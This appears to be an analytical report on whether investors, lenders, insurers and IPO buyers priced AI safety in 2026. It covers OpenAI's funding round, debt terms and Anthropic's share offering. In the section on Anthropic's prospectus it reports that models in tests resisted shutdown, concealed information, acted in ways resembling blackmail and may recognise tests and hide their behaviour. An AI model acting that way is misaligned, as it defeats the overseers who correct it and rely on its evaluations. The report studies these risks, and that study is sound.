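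The grades are also imprecise. The panel's membership changed between editions, the institute added two indicators, and the reviewers chose their own weights. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B− in the same edition that criticised the company for dropping the pledge to pause. An investor who relied on that grade alone would have concluded that the framework had improved.

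### OpenAI's search for funds after the summer incidents

The institute stopped collecting evidence for its summer edition on 3 June 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July. OpenAI's next funding round is therefore a better place to look for a reaction to the incidents.

OpenAI's reported target valuation at first went up. Gulf News' *OpenAI targets mind-boggling $1.2 trillion valuation in shock new funding talks* (2026) describes early talks at $1.2 trillion in mid-September, two months after the break-in. By the end of the month, OpenAI wanted to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion before the new money, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI IPO Valuation Target Reportedly Trimmed By $150B* reports that OpenAI justified the price by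 pointing to a sharp rise in revenue since July. These were OpenAI's own targets, and investors had not agreed to them.

In October OpenAI lowered its valuation to $1.25 trillion. Rai (2026), in *Why is OpenAI lowering its valuation to $1.25 trn*, gives three reasons from the *Financial Times*: investors resisted the higher price, technology shares were falling, and some funds had already put large sums into AI. By the end of the month OpenAI had also cut its fundraising target to about $20 billion, and some investors had reduced their commitments (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Funding Target Cut By $10 Billion As AI Slumps*).

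On 6 November, investors paid in about $11 billion at the lower valuation. They included the fund manager T. Rowe Price and Coatue, which had co-led Anthropic's February round. Four weeks earlier, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) had reported on a public dispute about OpenAI's dismissal of safety staff who had worked on the investigation of the July break-in. In early December OpenAI was still struggling to raise the rest of the money, and some analysts thought it might have to lower the price again, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*.

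The reduction from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion was 10.7%. The technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 fell 6.65% in October. If OpenAI's value normally moves one and a half times as much as the index, the market alone would account for a 10% fall, leaving less than a percentage point to explain. If it moves only as much as the index, about four points are left. The comparison is crude, because $1.4 trillion was an asking price and OpenAI had cut it before the month ended, but it shows that the reduction could have happened without the incidents.

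Investors who spoke to the press about the round complained about money. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *OpenAI* (2026), a Greek account of the *Financial Times* reporting, gives OpenAI's latest quarterly operating loss as about $13.5 billion, compared with $567 million at Anthropic. Investors in both companies thought the two valuations should be further apart. Anthropic's listing had given them another place to invest. OpenAI's revenue was also disappointing. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, puts it at an annualised $50 billion at the end of September, much lower than previously believed.

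None of these investors is reported to have mentioned the break-in or OpenAI's safety practices, but they may still have considered them, and reporters may not have asked. Investors who think a company is overpriced have usually lowered a forecast, and one reason here might be that OpenAI had paused training and shelved a model after further safety problems. The incidents do not seem to have stopped large investors from buying, and any discount was probably too small to separate from the effects of the falling market and the news about revenue.

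Safety affected OpenAI's finances more clearly when Altman chose to delay its public listing. He told *Fortune* in September that going public then would be "ill-advised" because the company needed more time for safety and alignment (making AI systems behave as intended). The delay left OpenAI more dependent on private investors. OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons to wait, since its losses would have been hard to defend to public investors that autumn.

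### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever was one of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023, but he soon regretted it and signed the employees' letter. He left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence the next month with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The company promised to build only one product, a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than people. It said its business model would protect safety work from short-term commercial pressure.

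In September 2024 Safe Superintelligence, which had about ten employees, raised $1 billion at a reported valuation of $5 billion. By April 2025, still without a product or revenue, it had reportedly raised another $2 billion at a $32 billion valuation.

Safe Superintelligence seems to contradict the other cases, because investors put billions into a company whose stated purpose was safety. They were not seeking only quick revenue, since the founders had told them to expect years of research before anything went on sale. But they had very little safety information to act on. The company had made a short public statement of its mission, and outsiders had no model to test.

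Talent explains Safe Superintelligence's funding at least as well as its focus on safety does. Sutskever had co-founded OpenAI and helped to start the modern boom in neural networks. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, did not make safety its only goal, yet it raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion in 2025, also before it had released a product. Meta tried to buy Safe Superintelligence that year and then hired Gross, which suggests that Meta also saw most of the company's value in its people.

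Investors may also have been paying for a small chance of an enormous success. A 2% chance of building a company worth $1.6 trillion is worth $32 billion today, ignoring the delay:

0.02 × $1,600 billion = $32 billion

The calculation is the same for a company with no interest in safety. An investor might believe that a safe system would sell better or face fewer legal obstacles, and therefore that the mission raises either the probability or the eventual value. That would be a financial reason to care about safety, but we can't tell from the valuation whether anyone reasoned this way.

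The investors' other holdings make it less likely that safety was their main criterion. Greenoaks, which led Safe Superintelligence's 2025 round, also helped lead Anthropic's May 2026 round. Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz invested in Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and were among the firms planning to join OpenAI's 2026 round. These investors appear to be spreading their money across the strongest research teams, regardless of what those teams promise about safety. A better test would be for the same founders to offer investors two versions of the contract, one with a binding safety restriction and one without, and compare the prices investors would pay.

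### Whether investors should have this power

*Determining the power of investors over Frontier AI Labs* questions how much control investors have over AI developers. People who worry about AI often assume that investors make developers less safe by forcing them to put profit first. Over many years, companies that ignore profit tend to run out of money. In the short term, investors often fail to stop the companies they own from making terrible decisions, as happened at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. According to the post, investors' power probably varies with the company, the type of decision and the time available. For example, they might be able to force out a chief executive but have no say in whether the company trains a particular model.

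One argument for giving investors more power is that somebody should be able to restrain executives. The post raises the possibility that executives could use very capable AI to take political or military control, or build their own ideology into it. Investors with votes and access to information could notice such misuse and object, but they would be a weak safeguard if they learned of it as late as OpenAI's investors learned of Altman's dismissal.

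Diversified investors also have a financial reason to prevent a disaster. An investor might have $1 billion in a developer and $100 billion in other companies. A reckless strategy might add 10% to the value of the developer, a gain of $100 million for the investor. If it also creates a 1% chance of an accident that wipes out a fifth of the other investments, the expected loss is $200 million, and the investor should oppose the strategy. This incentive can change what the developer does only if the investor recognises the danger and has enough influence to act on it. A venture fund that holds mostly AI companies has much less to protect outside the industry.

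The strongest reason for keeping investors weak is that their losses are limited. Suppose an investor puts in $1 billion, with a 90% chance of doubling it and a 10% chance of an accident that destroys the company and does $100 billion of damage to other people. The investor can lose only the original $1 billion, so the expected profit is

0.9 × $1 billion − 0.1 × $1 billion = $0.8 billion

The expected damage to everyone else is $10 billion. An investor who fully understood the danger would still have a financial reason to go ahead, unless the company were legally liable for the damage and had the money or insurance to pay for it.

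Many of the largest investors have interests besides the value of their shares. Nvidia sells chips to the developers it invests in, Amazon sells them computing power, and the group from the United Arab Emirates that joined OpenAI's latest round also negotiated over data centres. All of them benefit when developers train larger models sooner. Giving them more votes could therefore make a pause harder, even if they read every safety report.

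## Loans, bonds and insurance for AI developers

Ordinary lenders don't share in a developer's gains, so they have more reason than shareholders to study what could go wrong. They now have plenty of opportunity, because two deals to buy chips for Anthropic alone total $98 billion.

### What the developers borrow

OpenAI and Anthropic both began with bank credit lines, which a company can draw on when it needs cash. OpenAI got a $4 billion line in October 2024, and Anthropic got a $2.5 billion line in May 2025 (NBC Los Angeles' *Anthropic closes $2.5 billion credit facility*). By August 2026, OpenAI's line had grown to more than $5 billion and was still unused, according to Mint's *Anthropic may expand credit line beyond $10 billion*. Anthropic's line reached $15 billion in September 2026 (The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026)).

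xAI paid much more for its money, including 12.5% a year on one set of notes. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026 and took out a $20 billion bridge loan in March, meaning a short-term loan that a company expects to replace with longer-term funding. Reuters' *SpaceX refinanced debt with stopgap $20 billion loan before IPO filing* (2026) reports that the loan replaced five debts, three of them xAI's. In June SpaceX (2026) sold $25 billion of bonds that mature between 2031 and 2056.

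Other companies do much of the borrowing for Anthropic. In the two chip deals, a newly created company borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, whose rent repays the lenders. Data-centre developers borrow in a similar way. Mint reports talks on $15 billion in financing for Nexus Data Centres, which is building a site for Anthropic in Texas with Google's backing.

Anthropic also issues convertible notes, which Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* describes as loans that investors can swap for shares. Noteholders gain when the company's value rises, so their incentives are closer to a shareholder's than to a bank's.

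| Borrower | Debt | Amount | Price or main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bank credit line | over $5 billion | Unused in August 2026 |
| Anthropic | Bank credit line, September 2026 | $15 billion | Benchmark rate plus 0.75 to 1.25 points if rated investment grade |
| Anthropic | Convertible notes held by Amazon | $6.2 billion in June 2026 | Can convert into shares |
| Anthropic | Convertible notes it may issue to Broadcom | up to $42 billion | 9%, or 13% if it misses revenue conditions |
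| SpaceX | Bridge loan, March 2026 | $20 billion | Benchmark rate plus 0.75 to 1.75 points |
| SpaceX | Bonds, June 2026 | $25 billion | 5.35% to 6.65% |
| First company renting chips to Anthropic | Loans and notes | $35 billion | Broadcom guarantees about $29 billion |
| Second company renting chips to Anthropic | Loans, October 2026 | $63 billion | Broadcom guarantees up to about $43 billion |

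Bank credit lines are a poor guide to what banks think of a developer's risks. SpaceX pays its banks at most 0.11% a year on the unused part of its line, or $5.5 million on $5 billion. The banks hope to earn more from other work. Mint reports that Anthropic asked the most active banks to commit about $1.25 billion each, and that several banks were interested because they wanted roles in its share offering. A bank might therefore accept a low interest rate even if it has doubts about the borrower.

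### What SpaceX promised its lenders

The debt section of SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) summarises the terms of the bridge loan and the credit line. None of the covenants, default events, reporting duties or interest rates in this summary refers to AI safety, a safety framework or a suspended model. The bridge loan restricts borrowing by subsidiaries, prevents SpaceX from selling its Starlink satellite business outside the group, and limits changes in the nature of its business. Its one regular financial test is

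(debt − 85% of unrestricted cash) ÷ yearly earnings ≤ 3.75

where earnings are before interest, tax and the falling value of equipment. With SpaceX's published figures for March 2026 ($29.1 billion of debt, $15.9 billion of cash and about $6 billion of adjusted earnings over the previous year), the ratio comes to roughly 2.6. The loan may define these terms differently, but on these numbers earnings would have to fall by about 30% to break the limit.

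Suspending an AI model would probably not cause that. By SpaceX's own measure of adjusted earnings, its AI business lost $1.2 billion in 2025, while Starlink and its other connectivity services earned $7.2 billion. If SpaceX withdrew its chatbot Grok, it would lose subscriptions but could also save money on computing.

The summary describes many other terms only as "customary". These usually include promises to obey the law and to tell lenders about events that could seriously damage the borrower's ability to repay. They could cover a safety failure, but only if it was illegal or expensive enough to threaten repayment. A developer that failed to publish the framework required by California's SB 53 would have broken the law, but a fine of $1 million would hardly matter to a lender owed $20 billion. A covenant about safety itself would apply before anything had gone wrong. For example, it might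 require an independent audit before each major release, or let lenders demand repayment if the developer weakened its framework.

The full loan agreements could contain a term like that, although a company would have good reason to mention it to people buying its shares. Lenders can also choose not to enforce their terms. When SpaceX took out the bridge loan, the banks providing its credit line waived certain defaults and amended the agreement to match the new loan.

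### Conditions in Anthropic's debt

The Business Times, UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* and thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* also mention no safety terms when they describe the debt in Anthropic's prospectus. This is weaker evidence than SpaceX's own summary, because news stories and commentaries leave out most of a loan's covenants.

The interest rate on Anthropic's bank line depends on the company's credit rating. If the line were fully drawn, Anthropic would pay $75 million a year more at the lowest investment-grade rating (BBB−) than at an A rating. The banks would also give up their guarantees and security if two of the three main rating agencies rated Anthropic investment grade. Safety information could therefore change what Anthropic pays its banks even without a safety covenant, but only if the agencies took it into account.

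Suppliers that lend to Anthropic attach conditions related to their own products. Amazon's credit facility becomes available as Amazon delivers computing power, according to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. UA.News reports that Google and AMD tie some of their funding to lease obligations or to putting their equipment into use.

The Broadcom notes could penalise caution. If Anthropic misses its revenue targets, the interest rate rises from 9% to 13%, which would cost an extra $1.68 billion a year on the full $42 billion. Broadcom could then convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price, so $100 of notes would buy about $118 of shares. The penalty would be the same whether Anthropic missed the targets because it held back a dangerous model or because demand was weak. How likely Anthropic is to miss the targets depends on how high they are, which UA.News does not report.

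### How a delay could raise the cost of credit

A safety problem can affect ordinary lenders by reducing the developer's income while its costs continue. Suppose a system card persuades a lender that a regulator is 10 percentage points more likely to suspend the developer's main model for a year. If a suspension would raise the yearly probability of default by 5 percentage points, then

increase in default probability = 0.10 × 5 points = 0.5 points

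If lenders lose 60% of their money in a default,

increase in expected loss = 0.5% × 60% = 0.3%, or 30 basis points

Thirty basis points on a $1 billion loan is $3 million a year. It is also more than half of the 50-basis-point gap between an A rating and BBB− in Anthropic's bank line. A lender with no guarantee or collateral would have a good financial reason to read the system card.

The invented figure of 5 points may be too high for a large developer in the near term. According to The Tech Portal, Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, and $69.8 billion of its commitments were due within a year. It could probably survive a delay of several months even if revenue fell sharply.

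Lenders face more risk when they must wait longer for repayment. Anthropic's commitments come to $895.4 billion and run until 2045. Some are flexible, such as a lease with SpaceX that Anthropic can cancel from 2027 with 90 days' notice. But Muppidi and Hirsch note in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* that Anthropic must pay for the contracts it can't cancel whether or not it uses the computing power. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that slower growth against fixed costs could increase the risk of default under its financing agreements. A safety delay could cause such a slowdown.

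Lenders have more reason to price in the risk of a six-month suspension than the risk of human extinction. As thezvi points out, Anthropic's bonds and shares would perform identically if humans went extinct.

### When a guarantor replaces the safety report

Semafor's *Liz’s view* compares a guarantee from a large technology company to a parent co-signing the lease on a first apartment. The landlord no longer needs to know much about the tenant. Similarly, a lender with a strong guarantor can lose money only if both the developer and the guarantor fail to pay.

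Suppose the guarantor has a 5% chance of failing in a year when the developer defaults. The 30 basis points in the example become

0.5% × 5% × 60% = 0.015%, or 1.5 basis points

That is $150,000 a year on a $1 billion loan. Hiring experts to study the developer's safety framework could cost more than the information is worth.

Broadcom has partly guaranteed the $63 billion chip deal. If Anthropic stops paying its rent, Broadcom covers the gap between the equipment's sale price and 72.5% of the outstanding debt. For example, if the debt is $60 billion and the chips sell for $30 billion, 72.5% of the debt is $43.5 billion, so Broadcom pays $13.5 billion. Junior lenders, who are repaid after the senior ones, would be the first to bear the remaining $16.5 billion loss. The Business Times reports that the guarantee is meant for the senior lenders, so junior lenders have much more reason to care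 how Anthropic behaves.

Collateral has a similar effect. If lenders can seize chips and recover all but 10% of their money, the added loss in the example falls from 30 to 5 basis points. But that recovery depends on other customers wanting the chips. Andrew Giudici of the rating agency KBRA told *Fortune* that Google's specialised chips are riskier to rent out again than Nvidia's because fewer customers can use them. A safety rule that stopped several developers from training large models would make recovery harder, because demand for the chips would fall just as lenders were trying to find new customers.

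A guarantor has the same reason as a lender to examine a developer's safety, and Broadcom might do so privately. But Broadcom also sells the chips, and the analyst Gil Luria thinks it must offer such support to compete with Nvidia. Like the suppliers that buy developers' shares, it may accept more risk to make the sale. The professor Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh warns that these guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial system.

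SpaceX is the clearest example of a stronger company making a developer's own condition less important to lenders. xAI received a D for safety from the Future of Life Institute's panel, yet its expensive debt was refinanced through a loan to the whole of SpaceX. The Next Web's *SpaceX used a $20 billion bridge loan to slash Musk’s debt costs* reports that this cut the debt costs in half. Lenders could now rely on income from Starlink. The case shows that a poor safety grade need not matter much when another business can repay the loan, so the lower cost is no evidence that lenders approved of xAI's safety work.

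### What lenders and rating agencies ask about

Some lenders refused to buy Anthropic-related debt because they lacked financial information. Semafor's *Anthropic resists sharing financial info with lenders, sources say* describes $4.6 billion of notes that Broadcom had not guaranteed, apparently part of the first chip deal. Potential buyers complained that they had not seen Anthropic's accounts in detail, and some declined to invest. As the calculation above suggests, buyers without a guarantee needed to know more about the developer. They may also have asked about safety, but Semafor's sources did not mention it.

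The deal went ahead and raised the full $35 billion, The Business Times reports. As in private funding rounds, a developer that attracts enough money can do without investors who ask for more.

Public comments on Anthropic's creditworthiness also concern finance. Tony Trzcinka, who manages investment-grade bonds at Impax Asset Management, expected the agencies' decision to depend on the company's spending commitments, its short operating history and its "circular counterparty relationships". The last phrase seems to refer to companies such as Google that both fund Anthropic and sell to it. Giudici was concerned about finding new customers for the chips, a subject on which KBRA has published research. Neither man is quoted mentioning safety incidents, regulation or delayed releases.

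These remarks are brief, and a full rating report covers much more. An agency could also account for safety without mentioning it, for example by forecasting lower revenue because it fears that a regulator will suspend a model. To separate safety concerns from the rest of the revenue forecast, the agency would have to publish how the rating would change if a major release came six months late.

Anthropic's current rating is unclear. When the company filed its prospectus in October, The Business Times reported that Moody's, S&P and Fitch had not yet published ratings. Thezvi gives a rating of BB+, one step below investment grade, without naming the agency. That rating may come from a smaller agency or apply to bonds issued by one of the chip companies. SpaceX, by contrast, received investment-grade ratings from all three agencies soon after going public. Its new bonds then fell so much in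 early trading that lenders were stunned. Investors evidently thought the bonds were overpriced, but the fall isn't evidence about safety.

Bond prices could show a reaction that doesn't appear in credit ratings. Thezvi puts the yield on Anthropic's junior debt at about 8.5%. If a safety report led investors to demand an extra 30 basis points of yield on a bond with an average of four years until repayment, the bond's price would fall by about 1.2%. That is four times the fall in the share-price example for a safety report. A junior bond without a guarantee also depends more directly on Anthropic than its suppliers' shares do. Researchers would still need bonds that trade often enough to have a reliable price.

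### Why insurers exclude AI risks

An insurer can lose money on an accident that leaves lenders unharmed. If a model caused $1 billion of damage, Anthropic could pay for it out of cash and still make its debt payments. An insurer covering such claims would owe up to the policy limit. Insurers therefore have a more direct reason than lenders to study safety disclosures.

Some insurers have instead sought exclusions, clauses that remove a type of loss from a policy. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues urged governments to quickly approve or reject insurers' outstanding requests to exclude AI risks. They do not describe the insurers' reasoning, so it is uncertain whether any insurer read a system card before deciding what to exclude.

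Their wider argument suggests that the disclosures were of little use for this purpose. Insurers need to verify that a promised safeguard exists and works, but public reports rarely give the exact test conditions or reveal whether the company left out bad results. Several contributors work for organisations that assess or underwrite AI systems and could benefit from demand for audits, but the problem they describe is real for anyone setting a price.

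Suppose a developer wants $500 million of cover against a serious accident. The expected yearly claim is $500,000 if the probability of an accident is 0.1% a year, and $10 million if it is 2%. An insurer that cannot tell which is closer must either exclude the risk or charge enough to cover the higher figure, which a careful developer may refuse to pay. A more informative safety report could narrow the range of likely claims and make a sale possible.

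But better reports might not be enough, because many policyholders use the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million because of an AI error. The expected total is $100 million a year, and if the errors are independent, the actual total will usually be close to that. If all the businesses rely on one model and it fails for all of them, the expected total is the same, but the insurer faces a 1% chance of losing $10 billion. The insurer might exclude the risk even if it knew the probability exactly.

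The pattern of exclusions could help show which explanation is right. An insurer that used safety disclosures should offer better terms to customers of careful developers, or exclude some models and cover others. An insurer that cannot estimate the risk, or fears losing money on every policy at once, should exclude AI altogether. The exclusions would then apply equally to developers with strong safeguards and those with none, so a developer would gain nothing from publishing a better report.

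Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments buy frontier AI only from companies with explicit insurance for AI risks. This would push developers and insurers to agree on a price, and would give insurers a reason to ask for audits. However, the two most demanding levels of audit they propose are not yet feasible, and only the highest could rule out serious deception by the developer. Until those audits are feasible, an insurer would have to trust some of what the developer told it, or charge extra in case that information was wrong.

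## Anthropic's 2026 share offering

In November 2026, Anthropic became the first of the leading AI developers to list on Wall Street. Most buyers in an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, have to rely on the prospectus, whereas large lenders and private investors can ask a developer for confidential information before they commit money. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October. Risk factors fill 93 of its 335 pages (28%), according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

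The length of Anthropic's risk section doesn't by itself show that the company was unusually frank. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks before they go public. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that risk factors took up 38 of the 277 pages in SpaceX's prospectus, or 14%.

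### The safety warnings

The warning that attracted the most attention was that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In the full sentence, which DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) reprints, Anthropic attributes the concern to people inside and outside the company, limits it to systems that lack appropriate safeguards, oversight and security, and gives no probability.

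Other warnings concern Anthropic's own models. In tests, they tried to resist shutdown, concealed information and behaved in ways "resembling blackmail". The most capable ones could give "meaningful assistance" to someone building a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic also uses its models to develop new ones, which could inherit flaws that are hard to detect. It warns that new models may arrive faster than it can test and safeguard them.

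Anthropic could suffer even if its own models harm nobody. KSAT quotes a warning that a serious incident at any frontier developer could cause a public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses".

### Which warnings an investor could use

A warning can change a valuation if an investor learns something from it about how likely a loss is, how large it would be or when it might come. The existential warning provides no such information. It would apply equally to OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so it gives no reason to prefer one developer to another. The warnings about hackers and dishonest employees protect Anthropic if a shareholder later sues, but they are also uninformative because most readers could have guessed them.

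The sections on computing contracts are much more precise, with amounts an analyst can put directly into a forecast. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX's AI business by 2029.

A few of the safety statements are specific enough to use. In the unpublished September draft that Wang and Soni reviewed, Anthropic said that its models may recognise when it is testing them, which is "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". This should make investors trust a reassuring system card less. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and that tests catch 90% of dangerous models and never fail a safe one. If the model passes,

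chance it is dangerous = (0.10 × 0.10) ÷ (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90) ≈ 1.1%

If half of the dangerous models that the tests would have caught recognise the tests and hide their behaviour, the tests catch only 45% of dangerous models. A model that passes then has a 5.8% chance of being dangerous, about five times as high as if no models hid their behaviour. The investor would still need to know how often models hide their behaviour.

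Anthropic also explained in the draft that a pause would be expensive because new models drive its revenue and a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier. In the public filing, the company says the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, so shareholders could bear most of the loss.

The draft described safety work as "resource-intensive" with unclear returns, but did not disclose how much Anthropic spends on it. Anthropic had said separately that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. That figure covers one week and leaves out staff, so an investor can't use it to estimate a safety budget or check whether the budget shrinks when money is short.

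### Who controls the company

Public shareholders have almost no say in how Anthropic manages these risks. The seven co-founders together hold a Class F share that carries 50.1% of the votes, The Tech Portal reports, so they can win an ordinary vote even if every other shareholder opposes them. They own only about 10% of the company's economic value, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to protect its public mission, holds a Class T share that elects four of the seven directors.

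Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against the responsible development of AI. Before the filing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this duty could lead some investors to value the shares less.

Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, made the harshest criticism, writing that the share structure "would put Kim Jong Un to shame", according to Asianet Newsable's *Aswath Damodaran Values Anthropic At Under $1.5 Trillion*. He was complaining about shareholders' lack of power, not about safety.

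Outside shareholders will also find it hard to hold the trust to its rules. An investor or group must hold at least 10% of a defined set of voting shares for a year before suing to enforce the trust agreement, and throughout the case (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*). At the offer price, a tenth of all outstanding shares cost about $110 billion, more than the entire public offering raised. The actual threshold is somewhat lower because the defined set excludes the founders' Class F share and any shares the trustees own. Shareholders still have other legal remedies, such as suing over misleading statements.

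This structure could make Anthropic safer or less safe. Shareholders could not replace the majority of directors that the trust elects, whether they were angry that the directors had delayed a profitable model for a year or thought Anthropic was being reckless.

Under Anthropic's safety framework, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the trust must also approve the assessment if it relies heavily on the argument that other developers' systems make the risk unavoidable. Sharma, who advises on AI standards, wants investors to ask who would settle a disagreement between these groups, and whether the company has set aside enough money to survive a 90-day delay.

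Public investors can still sell their shares or refuse to buy except at a lower price. That pressure is weak for now because the offering and a private share sale left Anthropic with more than $100 billion in new cash, so it has less need to sell more shares soon.

### Officials' objections

Before the listing, New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, who oversees the city's pension funds, asked Anthropic to pause the offering until it had addressed safety and security concerns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the industry to slow down, and Levine argued in a letter to him, quoted by Daily Sabah, that the same prudence should apply to "the timing of an IPO". Anthropic went ahead with the offering on 19 November.

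The city's pension funds had about $7 million exposed to Anthropic, or 0.002% of their $330 billion. But some of their money tracks the Russell 3000, an index of US shares, and Levine's office said the funds would "automatically become long-term investors" once the index included Anthropic. If the city had $50 billion tracking the index and Anthropic made up 0.2% of it, the funds would buy $100 million of Anthropic shares, about fourteen times the earlier amount, whatever Levine thought of the company's safety.

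So the purchase would not show that his concern was insincere. A fairer test of the city's commitment would be whether its pension trustees try to change the funds' mandate, and how much cost they would accept to exclude one large company.

Six state financial officers asked for analyses of delays lasting 6, 12 and 24 months, which investors could use more directly. A company that published such figures would show investors how much a cautious delay would cost.

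Senator Elizabeth Warren also wrote to Amodei, arguing that the risks needed more scrutiny before ordinary savers were exposed to them. On 18 November, she complained publicly that Anthropic had failed to answer for the threat to Americans' retirement savings, DMNews reports. David Sacks, an investor close to President Trump who usually argues for faster AI development, had said in September that the offering "must be paused" while someone investigated a departing researcher's claims about the company. The sale still went ahead, and the price depended more on Anthropic's finances and the wider market than on these objections.

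### From $2 trillion to $83 a share

In early October, prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion, according to The Paypers. They lowered their estimates after a company briefing on its finances, and again after the Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4% in a day.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Valuation or share price |
|---|---|---|
| Early October | Buyers' estimates | Up to $2 trillion |
| Later in October | Estimates after the financial briefing | $1.4–1.5 trillion |
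| After 5 November | Estimates after the market fall | $1.2–1.3 trillion, or $1.1 trillion for some |
| 10 November | Price range in the prospectus | $70–78 |
| 18 November | Offer price | $83 |
| 19 November | First trade | $111.50 |
| 19 November | First close | $97.17 |
| 25 November | Lowest price so far | $73.85 |
| 30 November | Close | $106.45 |
| 3 December | Close | $121.04 |

The fall from the early estimates of $2 trillion may be smaller than it looks. At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion on its outstanding shares, but $1.5 trillion with employees' options and similar rights included. The valuation fell by 25% if the early estimates included those rights, and by 45% if they didn't.

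The safety warnings don't seem to have caused the fall. A Reuters story on 28 September described the draft's existential warning and also reported an expected valuation of about $2 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Buyers were still discussing that figure in early October. These were rough estimates, so a small reduction might not show up in them. The danger was also already public, since Amodei had signed a statement in 2023 that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

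Demand was strong enough for Anthropic to raise the number of shares on sale from 825 million to 980 million and still price them above the range. The sale raised $81.3 billion, and the total reached about $93.5 billion after the banks exercised an option to buy more shares (Ekonomist's *Dev halka arzın ardından gözler yapay zeka şirketinin hisselerinde*, 2026). The shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day, while the Nasdaq fell more than 2% (Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*).

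A price set this way mostly reflects the views of optimists. The 980 million shares were only about 7% of those outstanding, and most existing holders had agreed not to sell for up to 180 days. An investor who owned no shares and found the warnings alarming could decline to buy, but that does little to lower the price when other buyers want more shares than are on offer.

The share price fell below $83 on 24 November and reached its low the next day, but had set a record by 3 December, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq debut* reports the record close that day. Because the stock lost more than a third of its value in a week and then regained it, its price is a poor measure of how investors judged a paragraph in the prospectus.

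### What the analysts valued

Analysts have to list the assumptions behind a valuation, so their work can show whether safety affected the result. The valuations below come from firms other than the banks that sold the shares; analysts at those banks had to wait before publishing. *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), from a German investor website, gives the methods behind several of the valuations, and Asianet Newsable's *How High Can ANT Stock Go?* covers others.

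| Analyst | Value per share | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Melius Research | $155 in two years | About six times expected revenue of $430 billion in 2029 |
| Needham | $150 | About 18 times expected revenue in 2027 |
| William Blair | $130–150 | 17 to 20 times expected revenue in 2027 |
| New Street Research | $105 | Revenue of $505 billion in 2030, with a sixfold rise in computing capacity |
| Morningstar | $92 | Revenue growth of 47% a year for five years |
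| Aswath Damodaran | $77 | Revenue approaching $1 trillion in a decade, less the costs of regulation and computing |

Melius' figure is less extreme than it looks because it is a target for two years from now. Discounted at 9.74% a year, the cost of capital Damodaran used, it is worth about $129 today. Melius expects that lower costs of running the models will support high profits.

Morningstar rates Anthropic's uncertainty "Very High", and its estimates range from $25 to $188 a share. Morningstar's *Anthropic IPO* attributes the uncertainty to how quickly businesses adopt AI and whether larger models keep improving. The low estimate assumes slow adoption, technical limits and delays in getting computing power. A slowdown for safety reasons could cause some of these problems, but Morningstar does not list one among its assumptions.

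Damodaran made the clearest safety-related adjustment. Mint's *Anthropic IPO mega valuation* reports that his original model lowered Anthropic's future profit margin to 27.5% for "regulatory drag". In his best case, he removed the drag, raised the margin to 40%, lowered the cost of capital and valued the company at $4.04 trillion. In his worst case, the equity value is negative and Anthropic fails. He later assumed more regulatory drag and higher computing costs, which together cut his estimate by roughly $100 billion (Asianet Newsable's *Aswath Damodaran Valued Anthropic At $77 A Share*). Regulatory drag could come from many kinds of law, so the adjustment doesn't measure how dangerous he thinks the models are.

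Safety also raised some valuations. Morningstar lists "safety alignment training", research skills and the use of AI to develop better models among the assets that protect Anthropic from competitors. Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook, a research firm that Morningstar owns, said that open-weight models often lack the guardrails and safety record that businesses want for important work, which helps companies like Anthropic charge more (Morningstar's *What the Anthropic IPO Means for Client Portfolios*).

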